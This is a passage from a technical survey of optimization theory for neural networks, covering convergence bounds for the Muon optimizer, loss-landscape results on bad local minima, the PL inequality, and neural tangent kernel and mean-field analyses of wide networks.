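f(W⁺) ≤ f(W) − η(1 − δ)‖∇f(W)‖\* + η²L(1 + δ)²/2

Here ‖∇f(W)‖\* is the sum of the gradient's singular values, and L is the smoothness constant when a step's length is measured by its largest singular value. The loss is guaranteed to fall for small η only if δ is below 1. With the best constant step size, the bound on the gradient is (1 + δ)/(1 − δ) times the bound for the exact method.

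If the singular values of the update lie between 0.7 and 1.2, δ is 0.3 and the factor is 1.9, so the guarantee requires about 3.4 times as many steps. A singular value of 0.0001 makes δ about 0.95 and the factor 39, which requires about 1,500 times as many steps. No δ below 1 covers every matrix, because the error approaches 1 as the smallest singular value shrinks. *On MUON optimization* (2026) proves lower bounds on this error for simple example problems.

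But the bound is too pessimistic when some singular values are small. Suppose the gradient has singular values 1 and 0.0001. The approximate update barely moves in the second direction, but moving further there would reduce the loss very little. The first-order decrease in the loss is 70% of what the exact update gives, while the bound guarantees only 5%.

Peng, Wang and Yu (2026), in *Convergence of Practical Muon with Finite Newton–Schulz Iterations and Nesterov Momentum*, avoid the problem by bounding the ratio of each singular value after the five iterations to its value before them, instead of comparing the update with the exact one. This ratio always lies between 0.68 and 485, so the update points partly along the momentum and can't be too long. Their theorem covers several layers updated together and the Nesterov variant of momentum in Muon's original code. It bounds the average gradient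 by a term of order 1/T^(1/4) after T steps, the same order as for SGD. It assumes relaxed smoothness with fixed constants, a condition that fails for the smallest deep network.

The wide range of ratios makes the constants very large. With the simplest settings, the noise term in the bound is roughly 1,400·S/T^(1/4), where S is the sum of the layers' noise levels and T is the number of steps. This term falls to S only after about 4 trillion steps. Peng and colleagues say they do not claim a small constant.

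*Convergence of Practical Muon* (2026) proves the same order for Newton–Schulz steps combined with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Its bound grows more slowly with the dimension d than the best known bound for AdamW, by a factor of √d. Both are upper bounds, so the comparison doesn't prove that Muon is faster.

### Prescribed and tuned step sizes

All of these proofs need the step size to shrink as training gets longer. Exact orthogonalisation discards the size of the gradient, so with a fixed step size Muon's steps don't get shorter near a minimum. For example, if the matrix has a single entry, orth(M) is the sign of M, and on the loss w²/2 the weight ends up jumping back and forth across the minimum.

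Peng and colleagues set η proportional to T^(−3/4) and 1 − β proportional to T^(−1/2), so a run twice as long should use a 41% smaller step size and a 29% smaller 1 − β from the first step. Engineers usually fix β at 0.9 or 0.95, which means the noise term in the bound no longer shrinks with T. *Last-Iterate Stationarity of Muon with Finitely Many Newton-Schulz Iterations* (2026) shows that bounded noise can prevent convergence when the step size and momentum are fixed. Convergence returns if the step size shrinks and β rises towards 1. Schmidt argues that machine learning rarely needs exact convergence, since a small enough constant step size brings the gradient as close to zero as needed.

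In the thesis *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning*, the theorem for noisy gradients uses a step size that shrinks like k^(−3/4) at step k, which is a factor of about 600 over 5,000 steps. But the thesis's own NanoGPT run kept its tuned step sizes constant.

The theory makes a more useful prediction about how the step size should change with the accuracy of the approximation. For noisy gradients, Shulgin and colleagues derive a best step size proportional to (1 + δ)^(−1/4), so a cruder approximation calls for shorter steps. They tested this on NanoGPT with PolarExpress, a more accurate method related to Newton–Schulz. After 6,000 training steps, the best step size was about 0.03 with two PolarExpress iterations and 0.05 with five.

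The tuned step sizes change in the direction the theory predicts, but by more than the formula allows. Because δ must be below 1, (1 + δ)^(1/4) can vary by at most a factor of 1.19, while the tuned step sizes differ by a factor of 1.67. The formula for exact gradients, 1/(1 + δ), allows a factor of up to 2. It may fit better, because each batch contained 512,000 tokens, so the gradient noise was probably low. The theory also predicts that a cruder approximation needs a smaller β, but the grid of settings was too coarse to test this.

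In longer runs of 12,000 steps, more iterations gave a lower loss, and most of the gain came from increasing them from one to three. This agrees with *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025), which cites experiments in which exact Muon performed no better than the usual approximation. Assuming an exact step is therefore probably a minor source of error with the standard five iterations. Jordan and colleagues advise engineers who switch from a tuned AdamW to retune only the learning rate, which is reasonable as long as the number of iterations stays fixed.

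Many Muon runs use a second optimizer, usually AdamW, for the embeddings and the output layer. Peng and colleagues leave the second optimizer out of their analysis. A proof about such a run would have to handle both updates at once, and so overcome the difficulties of analyzing Adam as well as Muon.

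## No bad local minima: claims about the whole loss surface

The theorems so far follow an algorithm step by step. Without strong assumptions, they guarantee only a small gradient, and the loss may still be high there. Other theorists studied the loss surface itself. A local minimum is a point with no lower point nearby, and a global minimum has no lower point anywhere. If every local minimum of a network's loss were global, or almost as low, any method that reached one would solve the training problem. Theorists call local minima that aren't global "bad" or "spurious".

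The idea had some support from practice. Researchers who trained a large network many times from different random weights kept getting very similar results.

### The spin-glass model

Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, explained this regularity with a model from physics. They took a fully connected network of ReLU units, which output max(0, x), and wrote its output as a sum over paths. Each path runs from one input through one unit in each hidden layer to the output. It contributes the input times the product of the weights along it if every unit on the path is active. A network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and one output has 7.84 million paths but only 88,500 weights.

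To make this sum tractable, they assumed the following:

- Each path has its own input, drawn independently from a normal distribution. In the example, 7.84 million independent numbers replace the 784 real inputs.
- Every path is on with the same probability, whatever the input.
- The network has few distinct weights, about 199 in the example.
- These weights are spread so evenly that every possible product of three occurs equally often.
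- The average squared weight is fixed.

The loss then becomes, up to constants, a polynomial with random coefficients. Physicists use the same polynomial for the energy of a spherical spin glass, a model of a magnet with irregularly aligned spins. Mathematicians had already worked out where its stationary points lie. In a large system, stationary points with only a few downhill directions almost certainly lie in a band just above the global minimum, and those above the band are saddles with many downhill directions. Choromanska and colleagues conjectured that SGD escapes those saddles and ends in the band.

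They also trained 1,000 small networks at each of several sizes on shrunken images of handwritten digits. After rescaling, the final test losses varied less for larger networks, just as energies varied less in larger simulated spin glasses. This is weak evidence about the surface, because the results would look the same if bad minima existed and SGD rarely found them.

Choromanska and colleagues described the assumptions as "possibly unrealistic". At a 2015 conference, they listed seven of them and posed their removal as an open problem. They singled out two independence assumptions as unrealistic: that paths don't share inputs, and that the data don't influence which paths are on. Kawaguchi pointed out a year later that the labels drop out of the simplified loss, so the model predicts the same surface for correct labels and random ones. According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces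 of neural networks* (2023), more recent work has stopped deriving explicit links between neural networks and spin glasses, and instead uses spin glasses as a tractable setting for studying gradient descent in many dimensions.

### Linear networks

*Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (Kawaguchi, 2016) uses none of the seven assumptions for linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no nonlinear units. It proves that, for squared error and networks of any depth and layer widths, every local minimum is global and every other stationary point is a saddle, under mild conditions on the data. Baldi and Hornik had conjectured the result about minima in 1989.

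The smallest deep network, with loss (ab − 1)²/2, shows why this is plausible. Suppose ab is not 1. If b is not zero, a small change in a moves the product towards 1 and lowers the loss. If a is not zero, a small change in b does the same. If both are zero, increasing both slightly lowers the loss. So no point with ab ≠ 1 is a local minimum, and the origin, where the gradient is zero and the loss is 0.5, is a saddle.

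Depth makes the saddles harder to escape. At the origin of the two-weight network, the Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and −1, so the loss curves downward in one direction. With three weights and loss (abc − 1)²/2, every second derivative at the origin is zero. GD with η = 0.1 that starts with all weights at 0.01 takes about 40 steps to bring them to 0.5 in the two-weight network and nearly 1,000 in the three-weight one. Kawaguchi proved that linear networks with two or more hidden layers have saddles with no downward curvature, but left open how an algorithm should deal with them.

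*Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) extended the result about minima to every convex differentiable loss, provided the hidden layers are wide enough. But a linear network can compute only linear functions, however deep it is. For ReLU networks, Kawaguchi kept two of the seven assumptions: that every path is active with the same probability, and that whether a path is active does not depend on the input or the weights. The loss then compares the target with the network's output averaged over which paths are active.

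The averaging removes the nonlinearity that ReLU units are meant to provide. A real ReLU unit outputs 3 when it receives 3 and 0 when it receives −3. A unit that is on half the time regardless of its input outputs 1.5 and −1.5 on average, which is a linear function of the input. The theorem for linear networks therefore applies to the averaged network, not to one with real ReLU units.

### Bad minima in ReLU networks

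*Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2017) tests the conjecture on a problem that ought to favour it. The targets come from a network of k ReLU units whose weight vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, and the inputs follow a normal distribution. The trained network has the same form, so it can reach zero loss by matching those weights. Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts for each combination of sizes.

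| Units in the target network | Runs ending in a bad minimum, same size | Runs ending in a bad minimum, one extra unit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |

Gradient descent stops where the gradient is tiny, but that doesn't prove it has reached a minimum. Safran and Shamir used a computer to bound the gradient, the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian and the third derivatives, without rounding errors. These bounds guarantee a true local minimum within 0.000002 of the stopping point. In the smallest example, which has six units, five each nearly match one target unit. The sixth points away from the remaining target unit, and the other five compensate by leaning towards that target.

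These minima refute the claim that every local minimum is global. They are weaker evidence against the spin-glass picture, in which local minima only have a loss close to that of the global minimum. The average loss at the bad minima is between 0.016 and 0.038 for every size, compared with about 0.9 for the best linear fit to a 20-unit target. No run with at least two extra units ended in a bad minimum, although the largest networks had only 20 units. However, *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Weight Decay Requires Both Large Overparametrization* (2025) finds that when training includes weight decay, a favourable landscape needs large initial weights as well as many extra units.

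Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks*, proved that bad local minima exist for almost any real dataset. Their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of at least two ReLU-like units and a single output, trained with squared error. If the examples are distinct and no linear model fits them perfectly, the network has infinitely many local minima with the same training loss as the best linear model.

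A network with two ReLU units can perfectly fit three examples with inputs −1, 0 and 1 and targets 1, 0 and 1 by computing max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The best straight line predicts 2/3 everywhere and has a loss of 1/3. If both units have a large positive bias, they are on for all three examples, and the output weights can be chosen so that the network predicts 2/3 for each. After any small change to the parameters, both units are still on, so the output is still a straight line in x and the loss can't be below 1/3. The network is therefore at a local minimum, even though a perfect fit exists. Yun and colleagues also built a three-example dataset on which networks with sigmoid, tanh and several other smooth units have the same kind of bad local minimum.

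Unlike Safran and Shamir's result, this one holds at every width, even with more units than examples. But it only proves that these minima exist. A typical random start leaves each unit on for only some of the examples, so training begins outside the region used in the construction, and the theorem doesn't show that GD ever enters it. These minima are also flat, and in a sufficiently wide network a path leads from them to a lower loss without the loss ever rising, although GD can't find it from a point where the gradient is zero. An explanation of why training works therefore has to account for the starting point and the path GD takes, as well as the loss surface.

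### The PL inequality and its rate

A theorist can also assume a direct link between gradient and loss, without classifying every stationary point. The PL inequality, which Polyak proposed in 1963, requires

½‖∇f(w)‖² ≥ μ(f(w) − f*)

for some fixed μ > 0. A small gradient then implies a low loss.

The rate follows in two lines. With η = 1/L, the descent lemma gives f(w⁺) ≤ f(w) − ‖∇f(w)‖²/(2L). The PL inequality says that the squared gradient is at least 2μ(f(w) − f*). Substituting this and subtracting f* from both sides gives

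f(w⁺) − f* ≤ (1 − μ/L)(f(w) − f*)

So every step removes at least a fraction μ/L of the remaining gap. With L = 1,000 and μ = 1, that is a thousandth per step, which explains the 7,000 steps in the first section's running example. In *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016) showed that the inequality is weaker than the main conditions theorists had used over the previous 25 years to prove such rates without strong convexity.

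It is still demanding. Wherever the gradient is zero, the loss must equal f*, so the inequality forbids saddles as well as bad minima. Even the smallest deep network violates it, although its loss has no bad minima. For that network,

½‖∇f‖² = (a² + b²)·f

exactly. Wherever the network fits perfectly, a² + b² is at least 2, so the inequality holds nearby with μ close to 2 or more. At the origin a² + b² is zero, and no positive μ works.

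### Interpolation and constant steps

If some weights fit every example perfectly, the noise in SGD fades as the loss falls. For example, suppose two examples have losses w²/2 and 2w², both lowest at w = 0. At η = 0.1, a step on the first multiplies w by 0.9 and a step on the second multiplies it by 0.6, so SGD converges whichever it draws. The losses (w − 1)²/2 and (w + 1)²/2 from the previous section are lowest at different points, w = 1 and w = −1, so SGD keeps jumping.

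The general argument applies the descent lemma to one example at a time. Suppose that each example's loss fᵢ is L-smooth and never negative. A step of 1/L along its own gradient would lower fᵢ by at least ‖∇fᵢ(w)‖²/(2L). Since fᵢ can't drop below zero, ‖∇fᵢ(w)‖² ≤ 2L·fᵢ(w). Averaged over the examples, the squared size of the stochastic gradient is at most 2L·f(w). Under interpolation f* is zero, and combining this bound with the descent lemma and the PL inequality gives

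E f(w⁺) ≤ (1 − 2ημ + η²L²)·f(w)

For any fixed step size η below 2μ/L², the expected loss shrinks by a constant factor per step. At the best choice, η = μ/L², the factor is 1 − μ²/L². With L = 1,000 and μ = 1, SGD takes 6.9 million steps, each using one example, to cut the loss by a factor of 1,000. GD needs only 7,000 steps, but on a training set of 50,000 examples it computes 350 million example gradients.

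Convexity allows much larger steps. When the example losses are convex and their average is strongly convex, *The Power of Interpolation* (2017) proves exponential convergence for batches of m examples with

η = m/(Lₘₐₓ + (m − 1)L)

where Lₘₐₓ is the smoothness constant of the individual losses and L that of their average. If Lₘₐₓ is 1,000 and L is 10, the step size rises from 0.001 for one example to 0.0092 for ten, almost in proportion to the batch. From 100 to 1,000 examples it only goes from 0.05 to 0.09.

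### Why language models don't fit

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose "She ordered a cup of" is followed by "tea" in half of the training sentences and "coffee" in the other half. The best prediction gives each word a probability of ½, for a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. At that point the gradients from the "tea" and "coffee" sentences are equal and opposite, so the average gradient is zero. Each example's gradient is still nonzero, so SGD with a constant step size never settles. In principle, a model could use the wider context to memorise how every sentence ends, but language models usually train on far more words than they have weights. In *Is numerical optimization theory irrelevant to machine learning practice in 2026?*, Schmidt adds that a model close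 to interpolation still gets close to the solution with constant steps, because little gradient noise remains there.

The PL inequality allows any minimum loss f*, but the proofs that wide networks satisfy it show ½‖∇f‖² ≥ μf, with f* = 0. A language model can't satisfy that version, because at its lowest point the gradient is zero and the loss isn't. The inequality may hold with a positive f*, but these proofs don't show that it does, and nobody knows f* for a real language model. Theorists still assume the PL inequality. The thesis *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* proves a bound for Muon-like optimizers under a layer-by-layer version, which it motivates by heavily over-parameterised networks.

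### A condition that allows saddles and bad minima

Islamov, Ajroldi and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Characterization of Neural Networks without Over-Parametrization*, checked such conditions on networks of ordinary size. The weakest known width requirement for the PL-type proofs grows as n^1.5, where n is the number of training examples. For MNIST's 60,000 training images, this means about 15 million units and more than 11 billion weights in the first layer alone.

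They trained a three-layer LSTM on two standard text collections and computed the largest μ that the PL inequality would allow, using the final weights in place of the true minimum. It was between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. At μ = 10⁻⁷ and L = 1,000, the theorem guarantees a 1,000-fold reduction in the loss gap only after about 70 billion steps. If the true minimum is lower than the final loss, μ is smaller still. They also tested the aiming condition, under which the gradient always points away from the nearest global minimum, so a small GD step moves the weights closer to it. During the first part of training, the gradient pointed toward the final weights, so GD steps would have moved the weights away from them.

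Their replacement is the α-β condition. Let wₚ be the global minimum closest to w, and let fᵢ* be the lowest possible loss on example i alone. For every example,

∇fᵢ(w)·(w − wₚ) ≥ α(fᵢ(w) − fᵢ(wₚ)) − β(fᵢ(w) − fᵢ*), with α > β > 0

Convex losses satisfy the inequality with α = 1 and β = 0. The β term relaxes the inequality, most where the example's loss is high.

Averaging over the examples shows what the condition permits. Let Δ be f* minus the average of the fᵢ*, which is the cost of fitting all examples with one set of weights. Then

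∇f(w)·(w − wₚ) ≥ (α − β)(f(w) − f*) − βΔ

At a stationary point the left side is zero, so the excess loss there is at most βΔ/(α − β). Saddles and bad minima can exist only at or below that level. Under interpolation Δ is zero, so every stationary point is again a global minimum.

For SGD with a constant step size of at most (α − β)/(2L), Islamov and colleagues prove that the lowest expected excess loss in T steps is at most

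D²/(η(α − β)T) + 2LηΔ/(α − β) + 2βΔ/(α − β)

where D is the distance from the start to the nearest global minimum. Longer training shrinks the term with D², and a smaller η shrinks the term after it. Neither affects 2βΔ/(α − β), which is twice the highest excess loss that the condition allows at a stationary point.

Islamov and colleagues found values of α and β that worked in every network they tried, including image networks, a translation Transformer and two Pythia language models. The larger Pythia model has 160 million weights and was trained on 2.5 billion tokens (words or word pieces), about 16 per weight, so it was far from over-parameterised. The smallest values that worked fell with larger batches and tended to fall with depth. They rose and then fell as width increased.

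But some α and β will work for almost any run. The tests take fᵢ* to be zero. Writing β = α − c turns the condition into

∇fᵢ(w)·(w − wₚ) ≥ c·fᵢ(w) − α·fᵢ(wₚ)

If every example keeps a positive loss at the final weights, a large enough α makes the right side negative enough at every step. The test therefore measures only the size of the constants, which determine the remaining error.

That error must be large for the LSTM. Wherever the gradient points the wrong way, the left side of the averaged inequality is negative, so βΔ/(α − β) exceeds the excess loss at that point. The remaining error is twice βΔ/(α − β). The theorem therefore guarantees only a loss higher than the network already had in the first part of its training. Islamov and colleagues acknowledge that they could check the condition only along the paths of particular optimizers and do not derive precise values of α and β for neural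 networks.

Several papers from 2025 instead keep the PL inequality but require it only in part of the space. *From Sublinear to Linear* (2025) derives the inequality for networks of finite width, in a region where the neural tangent kernel meets a certain condition. The paper also cites a proof by An and Lu that SGD converges with positive, though possibly small, probability under a related local condition. For very wide networks, the region is a ball around the random starting weights. *Large-Time Analysis of the Langevin Dynamics for Energies Fulfilling Polyak-Łojasiewicz Conditions* (2025) notes that having the inequality inside this ball is enough to prove that SGD converges, because the weights never leave it.

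## Very wide networks and the neural tangent kernel

The proofs that wide networks satisfy the PL inequality near their starting weights were among the first to show that gradient descent can bring a nonlinear network's training loss to zero from a random start, for any labels. They analyze how the network's outputs change during training instead of how its weights change.

### An equation for the outputs

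Let uᵢ be the network's output on training example i and yᵢ its target, and let the loss be the summed squared error, f(w) = ½Σ(uᵢ − yᵢ)². Its gradient is Σⱼ(uⱼ − yⱼ)∇uⱼ. Under gradient flow, dw/dt = −∇f(w), so output i changes at the rate

duᵢ/dt = ∇uᵢ·dw/dt = −Σⱼ(∇uᵢ·∇uⱼ)(uⱼ − yⱼ)

If Kᵢⱼ stands for ∇uᵢ·∇uⱼ, all n outputs together obey

du/dt = −K(u − y)

The n × n matrix K is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018. Its entry Kᵢⱼ measures how much a training step on example j changes the network's output on example i.

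Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of K. Then

d‖u − y‖²/dt = −2(u − y)ᵀK(u − y) ≤ −2λ‖u − y‖²

If λ stays above a fixed positive number during training, the error ‖u − y‖ shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λt). This holds even if the loss isn't convex.

Suppose two inputs are so similar that K has 1 on the diagonal and 0.99 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 1.99 and 0.01. If both outputs are too high by the same amount, the error shrinks like e^(−1.99t). If one is too high and the other too low by the same amount, the error shrinks like e^(−0.01t), because correcting one example pushes the other the wrong way. If the inputs are identical, λ is zero, and no network can give them different outputs.

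The equation is exact for any differentiable network. But K depends on the weights, so it changes during training, and λ could fall to zero before the error does.

### Why great width keeps the kernel nearly fixed

A wider version of the smallest deep network shows the effect. It has m pairs of weights, a single training example with input and target both 1, and the output

u = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₘbₘ)/√m

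Its kernel is a single number, the sum of all the squared weights divided by m. Working out dK/dt and combining it with du/dt = −K(u − 1) gives

K² = K₀² + 4(u² − u₀²)/m

where K₀ and u₀ are the starting values. With one pair and a = b = 0.1, K grows from 0.02 to 2 during training. With 10,000 pairs drawn from a standard normal distribution, K starts near 2, and if the output starts at 0, K ends at 2.0001. The 10,000 pairs share the work of moving the output from 0 to 1, so a typical weight changes by only about 0.005.

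Du, Poczós and colleagues proved a similar result in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2018) for a layer of m ReLU units and n training examples. The inputs have length 1, the output weights stay fixed at +1 or −1, and the output is again divided by √m. The entry Kᵢⱼ is xᵢ·xⱼ times the fraction of units that are on for both examples, so K changes only when units switch on or off. The proof has three parts.

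1. At the start, each of these fractions is an average over m random units, so a wide network's K is close to a fixed matrix that depends only on the inputs. The smallest eigenvalue of that matrix, λ₀, is positive if no two inputs are parallel.
2. While λ stays above λ₀/2, the error decays exponentially, which limits the total push on each unit. No unit's weights move further than √n·‖u(0) − y‖/(√m·λ₀), a distance that shrinks as m grows.
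3. A unit whose weights w move by at most R can switch for an example x only if w·x started within R of zero. Since w·x is normally distributed at the start, the probability of this is at most about 0.8R. Few units switch, so K stays close to its starting value.

The proof that the error decays relies on K staying stable, and the proof that K stays stable relies on the error decaying. Du and colleagues avoid this circularity by contradiction, supposing that λ first falls to λ₀/2 at some time. Until then the error has decayed exponentially, so the weights have hardly moved, and λ can't have fallen that far.

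With probability at least 1 − p, the squared error then falls at least as fast as e^(−λ₀t), provided the width is at least a constant times

n⁶/(λ₀⁴p³)

The same width is enough for ordinary GD with a fixed step size of order λ₀/n². An earlier proof by Li and Liang needed a width that grew with the target accuracy, so it didn't guarantee that any finite network would reach zero loss. The width in Du and colleagues' proof doesn't depend on the accuracy.

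### A PL-type inequality around the start

Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2022) restated the mechanism in terms of the loss. The squared gradient is (u − y)ᵀK(u − y), which is at least λ‖u − y‖², or 2λf(w). So wherever the smallest eigenvalue of K is at least μ,

½‖∇f(w)‖² ≥ μf(w)

This is the PL inequality with a minimum loss of zero. It only has to hold along the path that training takes, and it also limits the length of that path. Under gradient flow, the weights travel at most √(2f(w₀)/μ), where w₀ is the starting point. In the example with 10,000 pairs, f(w₀) is ½ and μ is about 2, so the weights travel at most about 0.7, while the weight vector has a length of about 141.

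The last step is to show that K hardly changes inside a ball of that radius. Liu and colleagues prove that the second derivatives of a wide network's output shrink like 1/√m while its gradient keeps its size. Within the ball, the output is therefore nearly linear in the weights, so K hardly changes. The loss still isn't convex, even close to a minimum, because the minima form a curved surface, such as the curve ab = 1 for two weights. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend the PL inequality over convexity for analyzing large networks.

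### From n²⁴ to practical widths

For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the n⁶ factor in the width bound alone is about 1.6 × 10²⁸. The smallest eigenvalue λ₀ can't exceed ½, so dividing by λ₀⁴ multiplies the width by at least 16, and a failure probability of 1% multiplies it by another million. The step size λ₀/n² would be at most 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, and at that step size GD would need about 140 billion steps to cut the loss by a factor of 1,000. These figures leave out constant factors.

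The behaviour that the proof describes appears at much smaller widths. Du and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 random points with random labels, for which n⁶ is 10¹⁸. In wider networks, the loss fell faster, fewer units switched and the weights moved less. Their proof deliberately used only the simplest probability inequalities, and they expected better ones to lower the required width.

Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, extended the theory to deep ReLU networks, including convolutional and residual ones, trained with either GD or SGD. Their theorem requires a width polynomial in the number of examples n, the depth and the inverse of the smallest distance between two inputs. They did not try to make the polynomial small, and they acknowledge that it may be too large to apply directly in practice. According to Zou and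 Gu (2019), in *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*, earlier conditions for deep networks required width to grow as fast as n²⁴. Zou and Gu lowered the requirement with a tighter lower bound on the gradient and a sharper estimate of how far the weights move during training.

Other proofs reduced the required width under different assumptions. A 2019 proof by Du, Lee and colleagues requires a width of order n⁴ for deep networks, but it assumes smooth activation functions, and the required width for fully connected networks grows exponentially with depth. Nguyen and Mondelli showed in 2020 that only the first hidden layer needs to be wide if the later layers don't get wider again. That layer needs about n units with a specially prepared initialization and about n² with a standard random one.

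For one hidden layer, Song and colleagues give a still lower requirement, in which the width times the number of inputs d must be of order n^(5/3) (cited in Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues, 2026, *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*).

| Width required, before constants | Units for n = 50,000 | Network |
|---|---|---|
| n²⁴ | 6 × 10¹¹² | Deep, the most demanding early condition |
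| n⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁸ | One hidden layer of ReLU units |
| n⁴ | 6 × 10¹⁸ | Deep, smooth units |
| n² | 2.5 × 10⁹ | Deep, smooth units, only one wide layer |
| n^(5/3)/d | 22,000 | One hidden layer, smooth units, d = 3,072 as in CIFAR-10 |

A network with 22,000 hidden units is easy to build, although the omitted constants and powers of 1/λ₀ could make the required width much larger. If the output weights stay bounded, the exponent of n falls from 5/3 to 1.5. This is probably the exponent behind the previous section's figure of 15 million units for MNIST. If so, dividing by MNIST's 784 inputs lowers that figure to about 19,000.

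Assumptions about the labels can reduce the required width further. Ji and Telgarsky (2020) proved that, for classification with one hidden layer, a width of some power of log n is enough if a linear classifier can separate the classes with a margin when its inputs are the network's gradients at the start of training. Random labels on a large dataset would not normally allow a useful margin, so the theorem does not guarantee that this small width is enough for arbitrary labels.

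Width alone doesn't make training fast, because the rate depends on λ. Under GD, the kernel's eigenvalues cluster near zero as the dataset grows, and patterns that change rapidly from one input to the next take longest to learn. Riedl, Spiliopoulos and Sirignano (2026), in *Convergence Analysis of Newton's Method for Neural Networks in the Overparameterized Limit*, address this with a regularised form of Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the loss to choose each step. This method has a different kernel, whose eigenvalues stay above a fixed bound if the regularisation is weak enough, so in the infinite-width limit the network learns both gradual and rapidly changing patterns quickly. The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer, and each weight's movement vanishes as the width grows. Each Newton step requires solving a system of equations with one unknown per weight.

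### Lazy training

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2019) called training "lazy" when the network behaves like its linear approximation, and showed that width is only one way to cause this. It happens when the output can move far enough to fit the data while the gradients stay nearly the same.

A network with two weights, a and b, is enough to show lazy training. Let its output be α(ab − 1), start at a = b = 1, and set the target to 1. With α = 1, ab has to grow from 1 to 2, and a² + b², which determines the kernel, doubles from 2 to 4. With α = 100, ab only has to reach 1.01, and a² + b² ends at 2.02. Multiplying the output by a large constant makes this network lazy. The usual 1/√m scaling also makes a wide network lazy, because its output is a sum of many terms whose small changes add up.

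Chizat and colleagues then scaled up the outputs of standard convolutional networks to force them into the lazy regime, and the networks' accuracy on test images dropped. They concluded that lazy training is unlikely to explain the success of deep networks on difficult tasks.

### Kernels against trained networks

If real networks trained lazily, an exact kernel should predict about as well as they do. Arora and colleagues (2019) found a way to compute the kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network exactly and used it to classify CIFAR-10. It classified 77% of the test images correctly, about 10 percentage points more than the previous best pure kernel method. The corresponding finite network, trained without batch normalisation and similar aids, scored about 6 points higher. Later kernels reached around 90% with image preprocessing and extra training images, but ordinary networks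 trained with the usual aids exceed 95%.

A gap of 6 points between a trained network and its kernel can widen with more data. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) compared learning curves, which show how test error falls as the training set grows. In realistic settings, the error of trained networks fell with a steeper power of the number of examples than the error of their kernels. As a made-up illustration, if a network's error falls like n^(−0.4) and its kernel's like n^(−0.2), where n is the number of examples, a hundred times as much data divides the network's error by 6.3 and the kernel's by 2.5.

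They also tried the kernel of a network already trained on a fixed number of examples. This kernel had some learned features but still didn't catch up. The network's kernel kept changing through most of training, although earlier work had suggested that it settles after a few passes through the data.

Progressive sharpening is further evidence against a fixed kernel. With squared error, the sharpness at a perfect fit is the largest eigenvalue of K, up to the constant factor from averaging the loss. If K hardly changed, the sharpness would hardly rise. But in Cohen and colleagues' networks the sharpness rose steeply, though it rose much less in wide networks, as the theory predicts.

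These experiments show that in the networks people use, the loss falls mainly through a different mechanism from the one in the convergence theorems. They don't contradict the theorems, whose width requirements the networks may not have met.

### A different infinite-width limit

Infinite width doesn't have to mean lazy training. In the example with m pairs of weights, divide the output by m instead of √m and multiply the step size by m to compensate. Each pair now contributes so little that its weights have to change by an amount comparable to their own size. The kernel obeys

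K² = K₀² + 4(u² − u₀²)

and no longer depends on the width. Starting from K₀ = 2, it ends at about 2.83 whether there are a hundred pairs or a billion.

Theorists call this the mean-field scaling because they describe the network by the distribution of its units instead of by individual weights. Chizat and Bach proved in 2018 that gradient flow on a two-layer network in the infinite-width limit, from a suitable initialization, reaches a global minimum if it converges. This result is weaker than the kernel theorems in one respect, since it assumes convergence and infinite width and gives no convergence rate.

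For deeper networks, Yang and Hu proposed a related scaling in 2020, the maximal update parametrisation (μP), in which every layer keeps learning features as the width grows. *Data Uniformity Improves Training Efficiency and More* (Wang and Gu, 2025) cites a 2025 proof by Chen and colleagues that SGD reaches a global minimum in the infinite-width limit of μP.

Guarantees at finite width are harder to obtain. Tsipory and colleagues write that finite-width results for the mean-field scaling typically need restrictive assumptions. They add that the theory mostly covers networks with two or three layers, because deeper networks may stop learning under this scaling. They couldn't extend their own proof to it.

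Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, compare such limits to those in physics, where a gas of infinitely many particles is easier to describe than a finite one. On this view, a limit is useful if its predictions match real networks, and the 1/√m limit matches them less well than a limit in which features change.

### Proofs for general architectures

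Several proofs from 2025 and 2026 cover many architectures at once without requiring the weights to stay near their initial values. They still use the equation du/dt = −K(u − y) or its discrete version, so each needs another way to ensure that the smallest eigenvalue of K stays positive.

*Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (Wang, 2026) uses analytic functions, which equal a power series near every point. Common smooth units such as tanh and GELU are analytic, and so are the attention and normalisation steps of a Transformer. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume. The determinant of K is an analytic function of the weights, so if it is nonzero for one choice of weights, it is nonzero for almost all of them.

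The theorem requires one layer near the output to have more than nd units, where n is the number of examples and d is the dimension of the inputs and outputs. With 50,000 examples and d = 10, that layer needs more than 500,000 units, but the other layers can be narrow. The theorem also excludes finitely many step sizes and allows a tiny rescaling of the layers, so that GD never reaches weights where K is singular.

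Let μₛ be the smallest eigenvalue of K at step s. If f is the average loss over the n examples, each step satisfies its own PL-type inequality, ‖∇f(wₛ)‖² ≥ (2μₛ/n)f(wₛ), and multiplies the bound on the loss by

1 − η(1 − ηL/2)·2μₛ/n

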